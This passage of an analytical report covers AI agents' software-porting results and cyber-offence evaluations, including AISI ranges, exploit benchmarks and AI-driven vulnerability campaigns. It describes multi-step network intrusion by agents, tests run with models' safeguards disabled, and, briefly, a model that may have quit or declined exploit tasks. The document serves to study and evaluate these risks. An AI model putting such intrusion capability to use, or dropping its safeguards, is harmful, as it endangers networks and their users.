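The Bun and Copilot projects show that agents can succeed at work that many engineers would have doubted was possible a year earlier. They are poor evidence of how often such projects succeed. An agent that completes only one rewrite in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt, and engineers are more likely to write about a port that worked than about one they abandoned after a week. To estimate its own chances, a company would need a count of all the attempts, including those that failed.

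The savings are also uncertain because nobody rewrote Copilot's software a second time without AI, so the "year or two" is one engineer's estimate. METR has the same difficulty with its longest tasks and also relies on informed guesses instead of measurements. A fair comparison would also include the hours that the supervisors and the rest of the team put in, and the effort of maintaining code that no one on the team wrote.

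Rewrites also suit agents better than most large projects do. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. Much of the work can also be divided, because agents can translate many files in parallel. METR would not call a thousand separate one-hour problems a thousand-hour task, and a port is partly a collection of such smaller problems.

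It is unclear how far this carries over to new software. Planned Obsolescence suggests that most projects lasting many months may consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. But Planned Obsolescence doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months, and no test suite exists for that kind of planning. In a port, the designers of the original program have already done most of this planning.

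## Tests of agents' ability to attack computer systems

Tests of attack skill go out of date even faster than tests of programming. The most detailed public record of agents' progress comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release. Until April 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run that finished. However, nobody responds to the attacks in these simulations, and the strongest results come from models without their usual safeguards. The results are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do than of what a criminal with a public model could do to a well-guarded company.

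### Retrieving a hidden text

Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score, because the hidden text that the agent hands in is either right or wrong. AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks of this sort. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest typically need more than ten years' experience in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

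No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each task tests one skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises such tasks as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing how defenders monitor their systems. The agent also gets a large hint because it knows that there is a weakness to find. For example, the fault in the web shop's order page is easier to find if the agent has been told that the page has one.

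### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Exploit-building benchmarks start from a known flaw, which the agent has to use to take control of the program. This is hard because many flaws at first only crash the program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 steps on five levels: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining control of memory inside the program's own protective barrier, extending that control beyond the barrier, and running code of the agent's choice.

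The 41 tasks in ExploitBench use real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, with its normal defences on. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it. A program then checks each step, so the agent can't pass by printing a message that it has succeeded. For instance, the program places a random number in memory and tests whether the agent's code can read it.

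The eight publicly available models in the study reached the faulty code on nearly every task and could often crash the engine. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, and it did so on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent has two hours to build a working exploit from an input that triggers the flaw, normally without seeing the patch. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview built 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 built 120. With the defences on, agents succeeded much less often but still built some.

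These totals look low partly because some of the flaws can't be used to take control of the program. Wang and colleagues estimated that 60–70% of them can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, or about $260 per working exploit when failures are included.

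The same model can score quite differently on the two benchmarks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 21% of those in ExploitGym, even though only ExploitBench kept the defences on. ExploitBench uses only flaws known or strongly suspected to be exploitable. It also supplies the patch and limits the agent's turns instead of its time.

Neither benchmark measures whether an agent can find a flaw by itself, or what it can do with the control it gains. Browsers also put further barriers around V8, so an attacker who controls V8 does not yet control the computer.

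In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The security company MindFort describes the version OpenAI used as a set of 20 V8 flaws, so the score isn't directly comparable with scores on the original set of 41. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on another version of ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score on the rebuilt version may be partly because public write-ups of such recent flaws are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The recent flaws may also be harder.

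### Doubling times

AISI estimates time horizons for its narrow tasks much as METR does for software, but it focuses on 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, or grew almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

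The suite is now too easy to answer the question. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

It did this even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it understates the abilities of the newest ones, which benefit most from more tokens.

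The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The choice of models matters less, since leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including some from AISI, and also found a jump. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

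### The Last Ones and the effect of more computing

A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether an agent can sustain such an intrusion. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes what this requires, which includes exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14.

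*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

Larger token budgets also helped. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and AISI found no point at which more tokens stopped helping. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at roughly $85 a run. The person running the agent needs more money to get this improvement, but no extra skill.

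In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. A newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, but the Cooling Tower result suggests an improvement. It also means that a safety test can be out of date before the developer releases another model.

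A 30% success rate could be very useful to an attacker, because ten independent runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. But this assumes that failures have no consequences, as in The Last Ones, which has no defenders, defensive tools or penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI had also planted a route through the network. For these reasons, it concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already gained access to.

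### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of these objections. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The machines run automated protection software, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators have a separate workstation.

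*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to take over a research department's systems by obtaining a scrambled copy of their administrator's password. The agent received no guidance beyond this goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An unrelated technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. The table compares these results with those on the two earlier ranges.

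| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
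| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so they differ here only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to this run in its headline. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but building a test and passing it are different tasks, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

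How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

A mistake in the set-up made the agents' task easier. AISI had intended them to break into an outward-facing machine first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal systems immediately, though they still had no login credentials. The result is evidence of what these agents can do once they are inside a network. This is still a realistic threat, because human intruders often get that far with a stolen password or a deceptive email. AISI plans to test starting outside and starting inside separately.

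The lack of active defenders is a bigger limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. During a typical 15-hour run, a security team would have had many chances to notice the attack.

GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was hardly better at evasion, scoring 52% against the older model's 51%.

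Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, believes its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy ran without a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. Its software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

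AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public would not get the same results from the released versions. The results better reflect what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing a copy of the model.

The lack of internet access and human help probably also held the agents back. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes that larger budgets or better harnesses could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search.

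All 23 successes were against the same network. They are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably break into Zero Energy, but we can't infer from them what share of real companies' networks the models could break into.

### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can recall a model's weights, or parameters, once a developer has published them. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match the best closed ones to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

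The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it had few of them.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out. Repeated attempts help only when an agent fails through bad luck rather than lack of ability.

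Later that month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

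Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on a different kind of test. Moonshot released the model in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. That is a gap of about five months, which AISI concludes has broadly held since July.

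One of the new ranges, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on its machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A successful Kimi run cost about $42 (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it and refused nothing.

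Neither model completed Zero Energy. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat that spring's large jumps, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has now partly repeated them.

### Does coding skill bring attack skill?

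Some people doubt that developers can build a good coding agent without also building a good attacker. They argue that repairing software and attacking it both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, form a hypothesis about what is wrong, test it and recover from errors, so training that improves these skills for one purpose improves them for the other. They also argue that a developer can't easily remove an agent's ability to attack without damaging its ability to program, because both depend on the same skills.

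There is good evidence that attacking computer systems overlaps with ordinary programming. The hypotheses, experiments and repaired tools that AISI saw in Zero Energy are also what one would expect from a programmer tracking down a difficult bug. But the overlap is only partial. The public models in Lee and Brumley's study could nearly always use a patch to reach the faulty code, which is ordinary programming work, but they almost always failed to build an exploit. Evasion is even less like programming, since a developer fixing a bug has no reason to hide.

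It is harder to establish that training for one skill improves the other. AISI calculated that time horizons since late 2024 doubled every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks and at a similar rate, every 4.7 months, on AISI's own cyber tasks. But METR's set includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the two measures are not fully independent. Both skills could also have improved because developers spent more on every kind of training.

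gentic.news reports that AISI sees cyber capabilities emerging from general gains in AI. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra fits this view, because it presents a general model that leads in both software engineering and cybersecurity. It doesn't settle the matter, since such a model may have been trained specifically for both. When a developer says that attack skill was a by-product, it knows far more than outsiders about how it trained the model. It also has a reason to prefer that explanation, because a by-product sounds less blameworthy than a dangerous skill the company set out to build.

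Specialised cyber models may be more willing to help than general models without being more able. OpenAI, for example, offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals, according to Thesis9. The existence of a model such as GPT-5.5-cyber, which has a score in Epoch AI's data, therefore doesn't necessarily show that cyber skill requires more than general training.

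Models also rank differently in software engineering and in attacking computer systems. GPT-6 Astra comes third on a coding-agent index but is well ahead of other models in attack tests, according to noze. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 built 7 exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, built 15. The newer model's attempts lasted 14 minutes on average, against 67 for the older one, so it may have given up early or declined some tasks. These cases suggest that the two skills are loosely connected. Successive generations of models tend to improve at both, but models of the same generation can differ considerably in how good they are at each.

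Kimi K3.1 Pro provides the most direct evidence on whether a developer can remove a model's ability to attack computer systems. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces "major advances in coding" for the same model, so exploit writing can apparently be held back while coding improves. However, the same model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

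These findings are compatible, because writing exploits is only one part of an intrusion. An agent can do much of the rest with stolen credentials, careless settings and existing tools. To use them, it has to log in to machines, read configuration files and work out how systems connect, which its legitimate users also want it to do every day. The claim that the skills are inseparable looks largely right for these parts of an attack, but too strong for exploit writing.

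Filtering the training data has a similar limit. A developer can leave out hacking manuals, but a published fix for a security flaw also reveals the flaw, as the patches in ExploitBench do. Removing all such fixes would also remove examples of the careful programming that customers want.

A fairer test of Moonshot's approach would compare K3.1 Pro, on both coding tasks and cyber ranges, with an otherwise identical model whose exploit skills were left intact. It would also measure how much work it takes to train the skill back in, since anyone with the weights can try. Reducing the skill also hurts defenders, because an agent that can't write an exploit is less useful for checking whether a vulnerability has been fixed.

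## Finding and repairing flaws in real software

Agents now find vulnerabilities in real programs much faster than people can check and repair them. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and the projects had repaired 629. Organisations that search their own code and have staff to repair it fix far more of the flaws they find. Whether searching makes software safer depends largely on how long repairs take and how fast attackers search.

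### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Suppose the web shop's order page came from a supplier whose software thousands of merchants use. An agent that reads the code and suspects that the check is missing has completed only the first stage, the search. Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it, judge how serious it is, and report it privately to the supplier. The supplier has to write, test and release a patch. Each merchant stays exposed until they install it, however quickly the flaw was found and patched.

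The largest campaign with public figures is Project Glasswing. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving organisations that run important software access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check that figure, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly.

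Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running counts for this work (Anthropic, 2026). The counts on 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in the project's code | 629 |

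Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. The security firms had reviewed the other 1,862, but they had confirmed more than three times that many findings. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it knows to be real.

Repairs are catching up slowly. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, according to a dashboard notice quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). That is 6%, compared with 12% in November. Many of the reports are recent, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest.

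The secrecy that protects users during those 90 days also makes the campaign hard to judge. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has partly responded by keeping a public ledger of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of its unpublished findings. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can check it against its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding down by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

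### How many of the findings are real

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they reviewed only 17% of the candidates and gave priority to those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. A finding also counts as confirmed if someone has already reported the flaw or if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the campaign's results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts 217 repairs, only 15 of them added in the two months to November, but this count covers only ledger entries with the status "fixed". KIberblick explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report.

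VulnCheck also cites more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic holds them back. This looks like a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are evidence of double counting, which is a fair but separate criticism of the headline total.

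VulnCheck has stronger evidence about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings waste time, because a team with fifty reports waiting will start with the ones marked critical.

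Only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic have been used in known attacks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the campaign worked and maintainers repaired dangerous flaws before attackers could use them.

### Organisations that repair their own code

Mozilla had the clearest success, with its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities for Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

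The better model may not account for all of the jump from 22 bugs to 271, since Mozilla's staff were also learning how to run such searches. Mozilla also did not say how severe the 271 were. Even so, the agents were clearly useful to a team that fixes fourteen times as many security bugs in a month as it used to. Mozilla could keep up because it employs the people who write the patches, and most copies of Firefox update automatically.

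Other companies' results fit this explanation. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker attacker than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At that point, 97 repairs were known from the open-source campaign. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

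The British government tried something similar. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine public bodies scanned their published code with the latest models. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

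One of the critical flaws was in the code of an important digital service. An automated process could run text from public comments as a command, so a stranger could have taken control of the process and perhaps stolen its credentials. The existing protection for outside contributions didn't apply because a comment, rather than a proposed code change, started the process.

The teams built their own tools and got the best results by giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence. One team had six agents check each finding in turn, each challenging the agent before it. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line of the results. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than structuring the work this way.

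### AISI searches its own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week trial in which AISI looked for dangerous settings in its own research platform. The team worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. They assumed that an intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

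AISI compared three ways of using the models. In the first, a coding agent read the source code and reported problems. This method took the least effort to start and produced the most warnings labelled high or critical, but an experienced engineer found that many were minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices. Senior staff spent so much time sorting the warnings that this method required the most labour of the three.

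In the other two methods, an agent tested the running system, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. Both found a flaw that let one user reach another's data without the victim doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and model fees for the whole project were less than £1,000. Testing a suspected flaw on a real system appears to remove many false alarms, as it did when the web shop's agent requested the second customer's order.

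Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, the trial also included the kind of monitoring a working organisation has. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some unusual traffic and repeated attempts to use credentials. This single trial suggests that an agent's intrusion can leave detectable signs that basic monitoring misses.

### What the reports are like to receive

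Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a small open-source project that a vast number of programs and devices use to move data over the internet. During 2025, people hoping for a reward flooded the project with AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Each report took moments to produce but much longer to disprove. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could return under new names. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

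*curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had written with AI's help. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that worthless reports are no longer a problem and that almost every report since March shows some use of AI. Mozilla's engineers noticed the same change within a few months, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* includes the heading "Suddenly, the bugs are very good".

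Good reports create more work for maintainers than bad ones, because maintainers have to act on them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and the posts published with it describe curl's main maintainers as overloaded by an "avalanche" of reports with no end in sight. Many of the reports involve combinations of options that no real program would use. The maintainers feel unable to dismiss even trivial flaws, because someone else will register any they refuse to.

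Anthropic's scanner has given curl both a serious finding and many false alarms. In September, it led an Anthropic researcher to one of the worst flaws in curl for years. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced the scanner as a service for projects that would rather have findings quickly than wait for a human review. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of the service's 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess.

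curl's security team confirmed that flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. For lesser flaws it went the other way. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report anything of low or medium severity in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get the fix, and sees no way to avoid it.

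### After the patch

A fix to a project's code protects users only once it reaches the machines that run the code. Mythos Preview found a way to exploit wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site could then look genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but each maker of a router or camera that contains wolfSSL must still pass the patch on, and owners must install it.

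*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers added to a project's main code but not to the released versions people use. These gaps used to be very hard to find, but attackers and defenders can now find them easily. The fix in the main code shows exactly what is wrong with the release.

The same problem affects every open-source patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens the custom of keeping flaws quiet until a fix is ready. Stenberg sees a milder version whenever curl announces fixes, as researchers immediately use their models to look for similar mistakes nearby. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to expect less time to patch, assume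 that intruders will get in, and connect fewer systems to the internet.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes that defenders can win because a program contains a finite number of flaws, all of which they can find with good enough tools. Others expect a dangerous period first. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, though several of them sell the tools they recommend.

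Aybars Tuncdogan's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, compares the new models with the hacking tools that spread in the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but defenders also adopted them for testing, and the two sides then competed over what the tools couldn't do. Tuncdogan expects the same to happen again, and expects the danger to be greatest before defenders have adapted.

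A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Attackers find a given flaw at rate a per day and defenders at rate d. Once defenders have found it, repair takes L days, including installation. The defenders are safe only if they find the flaw first, which has probability d/(a+d), and if the attackers then fail to find it during the repair, which has probability e^(−aL). The chance that attackers find the flaw before it is repaired is therefore:

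P = 1 − [d/(a+d)] × e^(−aL)

The table's last column gives the average time attackers can use a flaw, counting flaws they don't find in time as zero.

| Case | a | d | L | Attackers find it in time | Average time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.001 | 60 days | 53% | 531 days |
| Both search ten times faster | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60 days | 73% | 87 days |
| Only defenders search faster | 0.001 | 0.01 | 60 days | 14% | 16 days |
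| Both search and repair ten times faster | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6 days | 53% | 53 days |

When both sides speed up equally, each is still as likely as the other to find the flaw first. But attackers now have ten times as many chances to find it during the 60 days defenders take to repair it. Even if defenders found every flaw on the first day, attackers at the faster rate would still find 45% of them before the repair was finished, and only faster repair can lower that figure.

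Equal speed-up does help defenders in one way, though. Attackers get more flaws but can use each one for a much shorter time. Tuncdogan cites a RAND study that found secret exploits used to stay useful for 6.9 years on average. The change hurts a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years, but it helps a gang that needs only a weekend to encrypt a hospital's files.

The model assumes that attackers can find the same flaws as defenders. There is some evidence that independent searchers find the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, a group called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, another security library, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

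The assumption that repair time stays fixed however many flaws defenders find is less realistic, since curl's experience suggests that it grows. If defenders search ten times faster but the backlog makes repairs take ten times longer, the attackers' chance is 50%, only slightly lower than at the start. If a patch reveals the flaw, attackers find it almost at once and can exploit it on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. On machines that nobody ever updates, attackers always find the flaw eventually.

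The model also leaves out the defenders' best opportunity, searching software before they release it. Suppose developers search new code for 30 days and fix what they find before shipping it. At the starting rates, this hardly helps, and attackers still exploit 51% of the original flaws. When both sides are ten times faster, attackers exploit 54%. When both are a hundred times faster, attackers exploit only 5%, because developers fix almost all the flaws before release.

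This rise and fall resembles Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. In a simplified example, if each side independently finds 10% of a program's flaws, attackers can use the 9% that they found and defenders missed. That share rises to 25% when each side finds 50% of the flaws, then falls back to 9% when each finds 90%. Slow repair delays the point at which growth starts to favour defenders, and machines that nobody updates never reach it.

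Holley's optimism amounts to believing that Firefox is near or past that point. If so, later searches with stronger models should find fewer and fewer flaws. So far the number has risen from 22 to 271, though clearing a large backlog could cause such a jump before the number falls. New code also brings new flaws, and agents are helping people write a lot of it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so repairing them means moving to different algorithms, which takes far longer than correcting a few lines of code.

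The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both told the US government soon after finding the weaknesses, and officials helped decide how much to make public and when. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders do not know whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken it. In the absence of details, rumours have spread, including fears that banking would be vulnerable within weeks.

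Official statements have not settled the question. On 2 December three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, described "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this month may still matter a great deal for secrets that must be kept for ten years.

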